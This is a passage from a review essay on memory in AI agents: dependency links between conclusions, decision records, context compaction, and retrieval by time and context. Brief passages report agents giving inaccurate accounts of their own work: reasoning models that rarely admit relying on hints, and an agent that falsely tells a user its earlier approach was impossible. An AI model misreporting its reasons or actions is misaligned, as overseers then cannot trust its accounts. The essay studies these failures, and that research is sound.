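In the main test, the user stated what an object depended on in the same message that asked for its verification. In conversation, these often come separately. In another version of Fallout, agents with Tether published 0.6% of the objects with a failure upstream when the dependencies came with the verdict, 9.4% when they came in an earlier session, and 22.1% when they came in a later one. Missing links explain nearly all of these errors. Agents published 1 of 370 such objects when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

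A-Mem and Graphiti stayed at 2–3% in these conditions because their agents checked almost everything. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to trust their memory, the figures were 37% for A-Mem, 26% for Graphiti and 12% for Tether.

Tether also depends on the model that writes the records. With the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, agents published 30% of the objects that had a failure upstream. This was better than the 78% they published with facts alone, but still not safe. The smaller model often missed links, as well as failures that the user mentioned in passing.

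A test with 24 real security advisories for libraries in the programming language Go had a similar result. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked the agent to recheck the affected versions, agents with the fact memory published 62% of the objects that depended on a vulnerable version, and agents with Tether published none. When the user only mentioned the advisory while asking for something else, agents with either memory published about two thirds of the vulnerable versions. Agents with Tether still published none of the objects that depended on them, but only because newer, repaired versions were already on record and had triggered a withdrawal. Without that trigger, they published 54% of those objects.

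In the main test, the trigger withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct. It does so at every reading, even just after a fresh check has passed.

Tether as built would not reopen the library decision. It withdraws passing verdicts when a premise fails, but the agent kept version 2 because of a failure that someone may since have fixed. The same links could be used to reopen such decisions if a change to the server or the library also withdrew negative verdicts. Fallout has no such cases, and it states every dependency explicitly, whereas people often leave their reasons for a decision unstated.

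### Which conclusions need repair

When a premise changes, an agent may not need to redo every conclusion that drew on it, because many may still be correct. For example, a conclusion that needs only A or B to be true still holds if A becomes false but B remains true.

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In each of 50 simulated histories, a supply-chain assistant received 24 facts. Six were wrong, and each was corrected 20 steps later. Meanwhile, the assistant answered yes-or-no questions, stored its answers and based further answers on them. Only about a quarter of the answers based directly or indirectly on a corrected fact were wrong after the correction.

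In one study, researchers asked a language model to record links from each answer to the memories that materially supported it. In chains of reasoning five levels deep, following these links from a correction reached only about half of the downstream answers. Across all depths, however, it reached 95–100% of the downstream answers that were wrong. Random links, with the same numbers of correct and incorrect links at each answer, reached only about two thirds of the wrong answers.

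Chae and colleagues explain this with the idea of a *certificate*, a set of premises that guarantees the conclusion whatever the other premises are. If a conclusion needs A or B and both are true, {A} is a certificate. As long as A holds, B can change without affecting the conclusion, so a link to A is enough. If A no longer holds, the agent has to work out the conclusion again from all its premises, including B.

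Chae and colleagues also tried the rule psychologists used for causes in stories, which links an answer to a premise only if the answer would have been different without it. This rule missed about one in six wrong answers. If an answer follows from either A or B and both are true, neither is necessary, so the rule links the answer to neither.

Half the links were enough here, whereas every missing link hurt Tether's results, because an object in Fallout passes only if all its parents pass, so confirming a pass requires the complete set of parents. When Wang and colleagues deleted 5% of Tether's links at random, the share of upstream failures published rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. An agent that had a failed test and a licensing problem as separate reasons to keep version 2 could lose the link to one and still justify its decision, but not if the justification needed both.

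Recording links also takes computation, sometimes more than it saves. In Chae and colleagues' live test, links written by a model cut the number of answers to redo from 10.8 to 6.0 per history, with almost no loss of accuracy. But writing those links with a DeepSeek model took about 100,000 tokens per history and saved only about 2,500 tokens of repair. The questions were short and took few tokens to answer again, so the balance could differ for an agent whose checks take hours. Links could also save less on a public set of lookup questions, where each step depends on the one before and nearly every affected answer actually changed.

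### Restoring an earlier value

Withdrawing a conclusion leaves the agent without an answer, though an older record may contain the right one. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a client whose budget is $30,000. The agent is told that the client has raised it to $50,000, and a week later the user says that this was a mistake. The agent cannot restore the old figure if it overwrote it, and if it kept both figures in a list, it has no record of which one the mistaken figure replaced.

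The P-Mem system links each new value to the one it replaces and to the message that supports it. When someone retracts the new value, P-Mem follows the link back and restores the old one. In a test, it did this correctly every time, while a memory that overwrites old values always failed because it had not kept them. The comparison shows that the mechanism works, but not how often agents need it. On the LongMemEval benchmark, P-Mem was about as accurate as the best rival (52.6% versus 50.8%). On questions about changed facts, removing replaced statements from what the agent read cut outdated answers from 19.4% to 10.9%.

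P-Mem could also handle Tom's outdated remark about Priya's meetings better than Zep, because it can keep both conflicting values until someone resolves the conflict, or restore Priya's preference once someone notices the error. But a language model would still have to classify Tom's remark as a conflict or an ordinary update.

Some apparent conflicts disappear when each record keeps its source and scope. *CivicBench* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) had agents answer 400 questions from public data on four American cities. In such data, a count of complaints measures what residents reported, not how many problems there were. The paper tests a memory that works like a ledger, in which every entry carries the file, field, place and period it came from. The ledger combines entries only when their scopes match and leaves unresolved conflicts visible. Agents with the ledger did clearly better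 than agents without it in eight of nine comparisons, and the ninth was inconclusive.

### Decision records

Premises alone would not tell the developer in June what the agent had been trying to achieve or what else it had considered. Software teams have a format for this, the *architecture decision record*, which Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping these records for agents in a file called DECISIONS.md, with four parts. For the library, the file might read:

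| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Version 3 failed one test on the old server in March. It passed on all the others. |
| Decision | Go back to version 2 everywhere. |
| Alternatives considered | Move the service to another server (rejected because it would take a week). Run version 3 on the other servers only (rejected because we would have to maintain both). |
| Consequences | Features that need version 3 have to wait. Try again when the old server is gone. |

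An agent that read this in June would know at once that the obstacle was gone. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* calls the decision record the rarest file of this kind in research software and the most valuable to agents, because neither the code nor the tests can show why someone chose a particular implementation.

*Lore* (2026) points out two weaknesses of these records. They usually cover large choices, such as which database to use, but programmers make far more small ones, such as how a function should handle errors, and lose the reasons for those most often. The records are also separate files, so they go out of date as the code changes. *Lore* proposes writing the reasons into the message saved with each code change. Each reason then stays permanently attached to its change, but it can still stop being true. For example, a message from March would still give the old server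 as the reason after the company had retired it.

Writing such records takes effort, so teams are starting to leave it to AI. *GADR* (2026) describes an agent that drafts them from meeting transcripts. Senior developers found 23 decisions in five transcripts, and the agent's 17 records covered about 18 of them. For two of the meetings, the agent also recorded decisions that the developers had missed but the transcripts supported. But it sometimes recorded tentative discussion as an accepted decision, and once it listed an option as rejected when the group had not settled the matter. Such errors are hard to spot later, because a record of a decision nobody made looks like any other. The software architects in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) already used AI to write decision records but insisted that people should judge the reasons.

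There is little direct evidence that decision records improve an agent's work. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's code followed the intended design better after the model received a document describing the architecture. The paper adds that such guidance helps only if it is correct. But a description of a design is not a record of the reasons for it. No controlled experiment seems to have compared coding agents with and without a record of past decisions, their reasons and the rejected alternatives.

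### Rejected options and the limits of a lesson

*REM* (2026) argues against storing an agent's full log, even though this would keep every option the agent tried. One attempt at a task in a large codebase produces tens of thousands of tokens, most of them describing paths that the agent gave up. These make the record hard to find and leave the next agent less room for its own reasoning. Breaking the log into separate facts removes the clutter but also the structure that made it a solution. A short list of alternatives with the reason for rejecting each, as in a decision record, avoids both problems if the writer picks the right alternatives.

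An agent can also record a rejection too broadly. The agent in *CaliMem* (2026) stores both its measurements and its conclusions. It tried one form of rebalancing, and performance fell. It recorded the measurement correctly but concluded that rebalancing was generally ineffective. Because it read this conclusion before every later decision, it stopped considering other forms of rebalancing that might have worked. De Kleer's nogoods avoid this by recording only the combination that failed.

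Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, attach such limits to lessons that agents learn from experience. Each lesson in their system, DiscernMem, has a rule and lists of situations in which to use it and to avoid it. For instance, a rule for repairing code may suit a bug in the program but not a fault in the testing environment. The agent could have made this mistake about the library in March if the fault was in the server.

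When a lesson seems to have done harm, DiscernMem reruns the task twice, once with only that lesson and once with no memory. If the result is worse with the lesson, the system determines why. If the lesson was used outside its proper situations, the system adds an entry to its "avoid" list and leaves the rule unchanged. If the situation was suitable but the rule was flawed, a language model rewrites the rule, and the system tests the new version on earlier tasks before accepting it.

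Hao and colleagues tested DiscernMem in three systems for running teams of agents. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, it had the highest average score in all three, beating the best alternative by 0.5 to 4.3 points. The largest single gain was in planning, from 28.5 to 37.7 on one of the systems, while results on factual questions were mixed. This approach needs tasks that the agent can repeat under the same conditions. A company usually can't repeat an outage, for example, to see whether a different lesson would have helped.

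### Keeping the written reasoning

An agent that works for hours eventually fills its context window. The software around it then replaces the older history with something shorter, a step called *compaction*. Users complain that after compaction, agents abandon plans, repeat finished work or return to approaches they had already rejected.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied one such case in detail. A coding agent running the model Qwen3.8-27B had to find out why text copied from a terminal contained stray spaces and line breaks, and to fix one instance of the problem. It found a way to do exactly what the user had asked and chose it, but stated this decision only in its reasoning. After compaction, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible.

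The researchers restarted the session from just before the compaction, 35 times for each of three methods:

- The default method has the model write a summary, without access to its earlier reasoning.
- A popular extension called pi-vcc mechanically shortens the history and keeps the agent's visible text only from the most recent part.
- Woolford and Suzuki's own method keeps everything that the user and the agent wrote to each other, word for word and in order. It removes the reasoning but gives the agent a tool for searching the full session, reasoning included.

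Agents kept to the original decision about twice as often with the third method as with either of the other two. Without compaction, they kept to it in all 15 runs.

The old reasoning was apparently not the main cause of the improvement, because agents still kept to the decision significantly more often than with the other two methods when Woolford and Suzuki blocked access to it. The researchers conclude that a decision can survive both as an explicit statement and through its consequences in what the agent later wrote and did. When they read the agents' later reasoning, they found that agents mostly kept their direction if they had recognised their earlier intention before returning to the code. Agents that had to work out the intention again from the code often lost that direction.

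This is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether a coding agent benefits from a record of its own decisions, and the result is encouraging. A second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, showed the same advantage. But the test covers a single decision, which the researchers chose because an agent had lost it, and they were testing their own method. The result also suggests an easy remedy, which is to have the agent state its decision and the reason in its visible text before compaction. Developers can't always store the agent's reasoning itself, because many commercial models hide it or show only a summary.

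### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Even an agent's complete reasoning may leave out what determined its decision, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments sincerely explained choices they had not made. Researchers test this in language models by adding a hint, such as a suggested answer, to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on hints acknowledged doing so less than 20% of the time.

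*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes further evidence for and against trusting a model's written reasoning. Models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so part of the text cannot have contributed to it. But reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. An agent that compares test results from several servers probably needs to write some of its work down, so its account of the failed test may be fairly reliable. The account could still omit a remark in the instructions that changed the agent's decision.

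Researchers are also trying to detect unfaithful reasoning from a model's internal activity. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate this activity into words at each reasoning step and train a classifier to recognise where the written reasoning doesn't match the model's computation. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that has stored only the text from a commercial model could not use it to check an old decision.

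How much unfaithful reasoning matters depends on what the record is for. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an agent's action from what supports it. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without being a good reason for it. The developer in June mainly needs to know what supports the action. If the stored reasoning names the test and the server, she can rerun the test and learn from the result, even if the failure wasn't what influenced the model in March. Someone investigating why an agent deleted a database needs to know what influenced the agent, and the agent's own explanation is weak evidence of that.

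An incomplete reason can still mislead the developer. Suppose the agent chose version 2 of the library in March because its instructions included a manager's remark that she preferred it, but the agent recorded only the failed test. In June the test passes, and the agent upgrades the library against the manager's wishes. A log of everything the agent read before deciding would at least contain her remark.

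It therefore makes sense to store the written reasoning as a dated statement by the model, just as an agent should store "Tom said on 6 May that the test passes". The derivation links should lead directly to the test output and the manager's message, so an agent checking the decision later does not have to rely on the model's account of them.

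## How agents retrieve memories by contextual cues

Derivation links are useful only once the agent has found the decision they start from. Suppose that in June the developer asks, "Why did we undo the upgrade in March?", and three records compete to answer her:

| Date of record | Text | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | "Login test timed out on the old server. Back to version 2." | 0.62 |
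| 20 April | "Undid the upgrade of the payments library because of its licence." | 0.84 |
| Yesterday | "Developer wants to upgrade the library." | 0.71 |

The numbers are invented, but the order is plausible because the April record shares "undid" and "upgrade" with the question, and the March record shares neither. None of the texts contains the word "March", so the month in the question helps little. The agent reads the April record, which is true and on the right topic but describes the wrong event, and tells the developer about a licence.

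In *RaMem*, Yang, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe *context collapse*, in which records lose the context that would tell them apart, so records of different events look equally relevant. In one example from LoCoMo, a test built on long invented conversations, the question is which futuristic game a character called Nate was playing nonstop on 9 October 2022. They tried the question on their version of *SimpleMem* (2026), a memory that compresses conversations into short, self-contained statements. The first three records it returned were about Nate's gaming tournaments in April, June and August. The record that named the game, Cyberpunk 2077, came 32nd, and the agent answered "Catan".

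By the ratio rule for human recall, gaming is a poor cue because so many of Nate's records match it. The date would have been a better one. SimpleMem already searches by keywords and stored details as well as by meaning, so adding more kinds of search doesn't solve the problem unless one of them uses the date.

### Recency, importance and relevance

An early remedy was to add other considerations to similarity. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town with 25 characters, each run by a language model. A character stores its observations in a long list, and before acting it gives every record a score:

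score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance is the usual cosine similarity. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when it stores the record. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Recency is 0.995ʰ, where *h* is the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the record, so it falls to 0.89 after a day, 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after 30 days. The system rescales each part to between 0 and 1, and all three weights are 1.

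This suits a character who needs to remember this morning's conversation. It does not help the developer. If the model rated the March and April records 6 for importance and yesterday's record 2, the scores would be:

| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| April | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Yesterday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.41 |

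The March record ranks last, and no choice of positive weights could put it ahead of the April record, which scores at least as high on every part. Recency can favour recent records but not records from a particular time in the past. It also depends on when the agent last read a record rather than when the event happened, so a March record read this morning counts as recent. The model assigns the importance score when it stores a record, so the score can't reflect that a timeout will explain a decision three months later.

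The formula has lasted all the same. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use it, and *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) describes a recent simulation whose agents retrieve by a weighted score and store a model-rated importance with each memory. *GATSim* (2025), which simulates people travelling around a city, makes a useful change. Its agents search in three ways, by keyword, by meaning, and by place and time, and score a record *m* under each search *r* as

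scoreᵣ(*m*) = *w*ᵣ · matchingᵣ(*m*) + δ · recency(*m*) + γ · importance(*m*)

Searching by place and time can find a record that shares no words with the question, as long as the agent stored where and when the event happened.

### Spreading out from names

A question may also need two pieces of information that never appear in the same record. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, took their solution from indexing theory. A language model plays the part of the cortex, and a knowledge graph plays the part of the hippocampal index. The system works in four steps:

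1. At storage, the language model extracts facts from each passage. Names and other noun phrases become nodes, and the facts become links between them. The system also links phrases with nearly the same meaning.
2. When a question arrives, the model picks out the names in it, and the system finds the closest node for each. These nodes are the cues.
3. Activation spreads from the cues through the graph.
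4. Each passage gets the total activation of the phrases it contains, and the passages with the highest totals go to the language model.

The third step uses Personalized PageRank, a variant of the method behind Google's original web search. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains it as a random walk through the graph with regular restarts. A walker starts at a cue and, at every step, has a 50% chance of jumping back to one of the cues and otherwise follows a random link. The activation of a node is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. If *s* divides the restarts among the cues and *W* moves the walker along a random link, the activations *p* satisfy

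*p* = 0.5 *s* + 0.5 *W p*

The three meetings from the discussion of human neurons make a good test. The woman met Anna in Rome about work, Anna in Paris about a holiday, and Ben in Rome about a holiday. Suppose each item in a meeting is linked to the other two, and the question is what she and Anna discussed in Rome. With Anna and Rome as cues, the walker spends 34.3% of its time at each cue, 11.4% at "holiday", 8.6% at "work", and 5.7% each at Paris and Ben. The wrong answer, "holiday", ranks above "work" because the walker can also reach it through Paris and Ben.

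The fourth step corrects this:

| Passage | Total activation |
|---|---|
| Anna, Rome, work | 0.77 |
| Anna, Paris, holiday | 0.51 |
| Ben, Rome, holiday | 0.51 |

The links connect items only in pairs, but each passage binds three items together, as a conjunctive neuron or a barcode might in a brain.

HippoRAG also addresses cue overload by multiplying each cue's starting weight by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of passages the cue came from. A rare name therefore counts for more than a common one.

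Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the system on three sets of 1,000 questions that require facts from more than one passage. On one set, its first five results included 89% of the needed passages, compared with 68% for a good similarity search. The figures were 52% and 49% on another set, and 78% and 79% on the third. They think the gain on the first set was large partly because that set is built around named people and things. The questions test how well the system connects facts, so the results are little evidence of how well it finds one event among several similar ones.

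Relying on names is a weakness when a question contains almost none, such as "Why did we undo the upgrade in March?" In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the original system's focus on names made it lose context both when storing passages and when searching them. They rebuilt the system with newer models and tested it on simple factual questions. On one set, it found only 44% of the needed passages, while plain similarity search found 75%.

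Their second version, HippoRAG 2, makes every passage a node linked to all the phrases it contains. It compares the whole question with the stored facts, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The system found 78% of the needed passages on the same simple questions and 87% on the questions that require several passages. The second figure fell to 81% without the passage nodes and to 75% when the system went back to starting from names.

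Neither version gives time a special role. If the woman met Anna in Rome in March and again in June, the passages about the two meetings might contain the same names and get the same score. Shu and colleagues later put dated summaries into such a graph in REMem. They report that it beat earlier systems such as HippoRAG 2 by an average of 3.4 points on recalling events and 13.4 points on reasoning about them.

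LoCoMo is a poor test of the benefits of spreading. *PRISM* (2026) reports that following paths through a graph did not improve results on it. To find out why, its researchers examined 50 of the benchmark's 282 questions that need several pieces of information. In 36 of the 50, clues in the question led directly to all the evidence. They estimate that only about 17 of the 282 need a connecting link that the question doesn't mention.

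*AUGUSTUS* (Jain, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) uses concepts instead of names as cues. The agent stores a conversation about a dog, or a photograph of one, under tags such as "pet" and "corgi", together with a timestamp. A later search first finds the right tags and then compares the question only with the entries under them. In a test with 1.2 million images, this was almost as accurate as searching everything (78.0% versus 78.2%) and took less than a third of the time. But the task was to name what a picture showed, so the test doesn't establish whether tags lead to the right event. The search ranks entries by similarity and doesn't use their timestamps.

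### Retrieving the neighbours too

The search might still find the March record if it found something that happened next to it. Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024) built this kind of retrieval into the language model itself in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*. When a text is too long for the context window, their system, EM-LLM, stores the internal data that the model computes as it reads, divides this data into events, and retrieves some of them as needed.

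A new event begins where the text surprises the model. The surprise of a token *xₜ* is higher the less probable the model considered it, and the token is a possible boundary if

−log *P*(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ₋₁*) > μ + γσ

where μ and σ are the average and the spread of recent surprise, and γ sets how easily the system starts a new event. With μ = 2, σ = 2 and γ = 1, the threshold is 4, and any token to which the model gave a probability below 1.8% could begin an event. In the log of the March upgrade, a timeout after hundreds of passed tests would be a likely place. EM-LLM then adjusts the boundaries so that the contents of each event resemble one another more and those of other events less.

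Fountas and colleagues found that event boundaries based on surprise were closer to the ones that people marked in three podcasts than boundaries at fixed or random intervals were.

The system first retrieves the events most similar to the current text. It can then add the events immediately before and after them, imitating the contiguity effect in human recall. In the library log, a search that finds the return to version 2 would also retrieve the timeout just before it, even if the two entries shared no words. As in the temporal context model, however, this also retrieves unrelated neighbours.

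Fountas and colleagues compared EM-LLM with InfLLM, which cuts text into fixed-size blocks, on five language models. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, EM-LLM's average scores were higher by a modest 0.2 to 1.8 points. The best overall setting included neighbouring events for only one of the five models, although adding them gave the best result on 44% of individual tasks. Neighbours take up space that more similar events could have used, and EM-LLM worked best when they filled no more than half of that space.

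EM-LLM beat ordinary similarity search by about 30% on LongBench with one model. Fountas and colleagues attribute this gain to retrieving separately at every layer of the model, so it is weak evidence that event boundaries or neighbouring events help.

Nemori, a later system (Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses surprise for another purpose, relating what an agent should store to errors in prediction.

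### Splitting the question from its conditions

None of these methods treats "in March" as a condition that the right record should meet. RaMem does. It builds and indexes its records much as SimpleMem does, but changes how the agent uses them:

1. *Storage.* A language model turns overlapping stretches of conversation into short statements. Each statement gets separate fields for the time of the event, any time mentioned, the start and end of the session, the participants, the place, other named things and the topic.
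2. *Splitting the question.* The model separates what the user wants to know from the conditions a record must satisfy. For the developer, the first part is the reason for undoing the upgrade, and the second is the period from 1 to 31 March.
3. *Testing for overlap.* RaMem checks whether the session in which the agent stored a record overlaps that period.
4. *Merging.* Records that pass go to the top of the list. Records from an ordinary search by content follow as a fallback.
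5. *Answering.* The model reads the chosen records with their context fields still attached.

If the session ran from *s*₁ to *s*₂ and the question covers *t*₁ to *t*₂, the record passes when

*s*₁ ≤ *t*₂ and *s*₂ ≥ *t*₁

People often mention an event a few days after it happens, so RaMem extends the question's period by five days on each side. The developer's question then covers 24 February to 5 April. Of the three records, only the one from 10 March falls within that period, so the agent reads about the timeout first.

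A wrong condition could exclude the right record, so RaMem applies the condition only when the question contains a time expression that the model can convert to dates. Otherwise it searches by content alone. Records that fail the condition can still appear further down the list.

Yang and colleagues tested how the width of the margin affects retrieval on LoCoMo questions with a usable time cue. With GPT-4.1 mini, the record with the answer was among the first ten results for 74% of the questions with no margin, 81% with a five-day margin and 75% with a 14-day margin. A wide margin lets in too many records of other events.

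In another example, the question is what new hobby James took up on 9 July 2022. The baseline ranked the right record, about extreme sports, 44th, and RaMem ranked it first. The record RaMem ranked second, about surfing, comes from a session listed as ending on 9 July, so it also passes the test. The test can narrow the search to a period, but RaMem still has to search by content to find the right event.

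RaMem stores both the time of an event and the time of the session in which the agent recorded it, but the overlap test uses only the session time. If Priya first tells the agent in June about something that happened in March, the record fails a test for March.

### Swapping context between records

Most experiments on agent memory can't show whether binding matters, because a system with more context usually also has more text, more fields and a different search method. Yang and colleagues tested binding directly. They kept all the information in the memory but attached the context to the wrong events, by shuffling the context fields among records and leaving each record's text unchanged. A record from July, for example, might carry the session dates of one from September.

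The table shows the share of the 212 time-cued questions for which the right record was among the first ten retrieved. The row without session context comes from a separate experiment on the same questions.

| Context on the records | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81% | 72% |
| No session context | 57% | 42% |
| Times swapped | 24% | 18% |
| All context swapped | 24% | 18% |
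| Named entities swapped | 80% | 72% |
| Topics swapped | 80% | 71% |

Wrong session dates hurt retrieval much more than missing ones. When dates are missing, the agent searches by content and often still finds the right record. But if the dates are swapped, the right record usually fails the overlap test and ranks below every record with a wrongly matching date. Guessing missing dates could therefore do more harm than leaving them blank.

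The comparison is slightly unfair to the "none" condition, because removing the session context must have changed something besides the dates. Removing it made the search somewhat worse even on questions without a time cue, whereas swapping the times did not. But the SimpleMem-style baseline found the right record for 63% of nearly the same time-cued questions, which is also far above 24%.

Swapping entities or topics made almost no difference. RaMem writes each statement to be understood on its own, so the text usually already names the people and topic. The experiment gives strong evidence for binding records to their time, but no evidence that separate fields for people or topics help this system.

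Answer quality fell less than search quality. Yang and colleagues scored answers by F1, here a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. With GPT-4.1 mini, F1 on the time-cued questions was 0.60 with correct context, 0.56 without session context and 0.50 with swapped times. By default, RaMem gives the model about 44 records per question, so a record that fell out of the top ten may still have reached the model.

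Only about one in seven of the 1,514 test questions were time-cued. Judging from the published figures, the agent found the right record for about 75% of the others whether the dates were correct or swapped, as one would expect if the overlap test was switched off for those questions.

Context also helps after the search, because an agent that finds the right record can still misuse it if it can't see when the event happened. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues left retrieval unchanged but removed the context fields from what the model read. On the time-cued questions, F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.56 with GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.52 to 0.42 with the smaller Qwen3-8B.

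### How much RaMem improves answers

Yang and colleagues' main result is much larger than these experiments would suggest, but the two averages behind it are not comparable. With GPT-4o, they report an average F1 on LoCoMo of 39.06 for SimpleMem and 51.66 for RaMem, on a scale of 0 to 100.

LoCoMo's four kinds of answerable question come in very unequal numbers, and *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) counts between 96 and 841 of each. SimpleMem's average is the plain mean of its scores on the four kinds:

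(35.89 + 56.71 + 18.23 + 45.41) / 4 = 39.06

RaMem's average matches a mean weighted by the number of questions:

(282 × 47.31 + 321 × 60.09 + 96 × 25.58 + 841 × 52.87) / 1,540 = 51.66

The weighted mean is higher for both systems because the single-fact questions, on which both do fairly well, make up more than half of the total. Using the same kind of average for both gives a smaller gain:

| Model | Gain as reported | Both weighted by question | Both as plain means |
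|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.0 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The two formulas reproduce the published averages for all four models to within rounding, so there is little doubt about the cause. The question-type labels are a possible source of error, because *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) found that LoCoMo's paper and code number the types differently. The formulas match the averages when the types are numbered as in the code.

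The mix-up is understandable because Yang and colleagues copied the baseline scores from the SimpleMem paper, and both kinds of average are common. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), for example, weights SimpleMem's scores by question.

Even the corrected gains come from comparing results from different software. Yang and colleagues also ran a SimpleMem-style search inside their own system, with the same records and evaluation. In that comparison, F1 rose from 0.510 to 0.528 with GPT-4.1 mini (1.8 points) and from 0.411 to 0.446 with Qwen3-8B (3.5 points). In *HyMem* (2026), three runs of another memory system on LoCoMo ranged from 87.9 to 89.6 on a different measure, a spread of 1.7 points. A gain of 1.8 points from a single comparison is not much more than chance might produce.

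The improvement in search is clearer. Across all LoCoMo questions, RaMem with GPT-4.1 mini had the right record among its first ten results 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. On time-cued questions, the figures were 81% and 63%. RaMem also needed less text, answering about as well with ten records per question as the baseline did with 20.

Context can't explain all of this improvement, so some other difference between the two systems must have helped. Judging by the percentages, RaMem found the right record for about 103 more questions than the baseline did, and only about 39 of them had a time cue. In one published example, the question is when a character called Evan got back from a vacation with his partner, and the right record moved from 18th place to first. Yang and colleagues credit the conditions on time and participants, but the question sets no condition on time,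 and swapping the named entities hardly affected the search in their other experiment.

On LongMemEval-S, RaMem scored 80.2% and SimpleMem scored 76.9%. For this benchmark only, Yang and colleagues added a search for exact matches and a search of the original messages, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of context either.

Their count of context collapse also needs to be read with care. They report that when confusion was possible, the baseline ranked a record with the wrong context first 44% of the time, and RaMem did so 35% of the time. They counted a record as misleading if it came from the wrong time or session but shared a person, named thing, topic or keyword with the question or the right record. In a conversation between two people, almost every record shares a person with the question, and they counted confusion as possible for 1,482 of the 1,514 questions. Many of those questions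 need several records, but the count treats only one as right, so another record that the agent needs could count as misleading. The shuffle test is much better evidence that losing the link between an event and its time causes errors.

RaMem's records have no field for why something happened. Yang and colleagues list causes and changing goals among the kinds of context that would need richer records. RaMem can answer the developer's question because the question includes a month and the March record happens to mention the timeout. If that record contained only "back to version 2", RaMem could find the right decision but not explain it. A derivation link like Tether's could connect that record to the failed test, but neither group tried combining the two methods.

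## The case for contextual memory in agents, and the objections

RaMem's dates and Tether's links take extra work to write and maintain, but Pink and colleagues argue that an agent without such context would lose the ability to work on long projects. Their example is an agent that helps develop Linux, which has grown over decades to more than 40 million lines of code. The agent would have to draw on a huge and growing history while using a constant amount of computation for each new token, without its work getting worse.

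### Five properties of episodic memory

In their account, episodic memory has five properties. The library decision needs all of them:

- *Long-term storage.* Without it, the March record is gone by June, and the agent repeats the failed upgrade.
- *Explicit reasoning.* The agent must be able to answer questions about the record. If it had only picked up a habit of avoiding version 3, it could not tell the developer why.
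- *Single-shot learning.* The test failed once. An agent that needed many examples would have to break the server again.
- *Instance-specific memory.* The record has to be about this upgrade. "Upgrades are risky" is no substitute.
- *Contextual memory.* The record has to include when, where and why, and each of these has to work as a cue.

Human semantic memory has only the first two properties. Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, can have all of them except long-term storage. Pink and colleagues then judged the methods available to agents in early 2025:

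| Method | Long-term | Explicit | Single-shot | Instance-specific | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or compressed context windows | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Similarity search over stored text | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Search through a knowledge graph | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Further training on new data | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Editing single facts inside the model | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |
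| Training the model to know without a prompt what it knew with one | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Later systems have made the second and third rows outdated. Zep, REMem and RaMem store when events happened, and Tether stores what a conclusion depends on, all from a single message. The "no" for context was accurate for a database of bare text fragments, but it no longer describes external memory in general. The "no" still applies to reasons, because Tether records only dependencies that somebody states.

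The argument shows that an agent needs all five properties, but not that one mechanism has to supply them. Pink and colleagues propose combining the methods in a cycle. In *encoding*, the agent divides the contents of its context window into episodes and moves them to an external store. In *retrieval*, it brings the relevant episodes back into the window. In *consolidation*, it periodically trains the model on the stored episodes, so that the model can use general lessons without a search and the store does not overflow.

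Consolidation is the weakest part of the proposal. Zep, REMem, RaMem and Tether all leave the model unchanged. The idea also borrows from the standard theory of consolidation in the brain, and evidence from brain damage does not favour that theory for memory of an event's circumstances. Software need not work like a brain, but the table also counts against consolidation, because every method that changes the model is marked "no" for context. Training might teach an agent to be careful with old servers. But if the agent also has to say which test failed in March, it must keep the record, so consolidation frees no space.

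### Reading the whole history

One objection is that an agent would need no separate memory if its context window could hold everything. Pink and colleagues call unlimited windows speculative. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) adds that rereading a whole history at every step would be very inefficient, that agents may eventually run for decades, and that models have performed worse with longer inputs.

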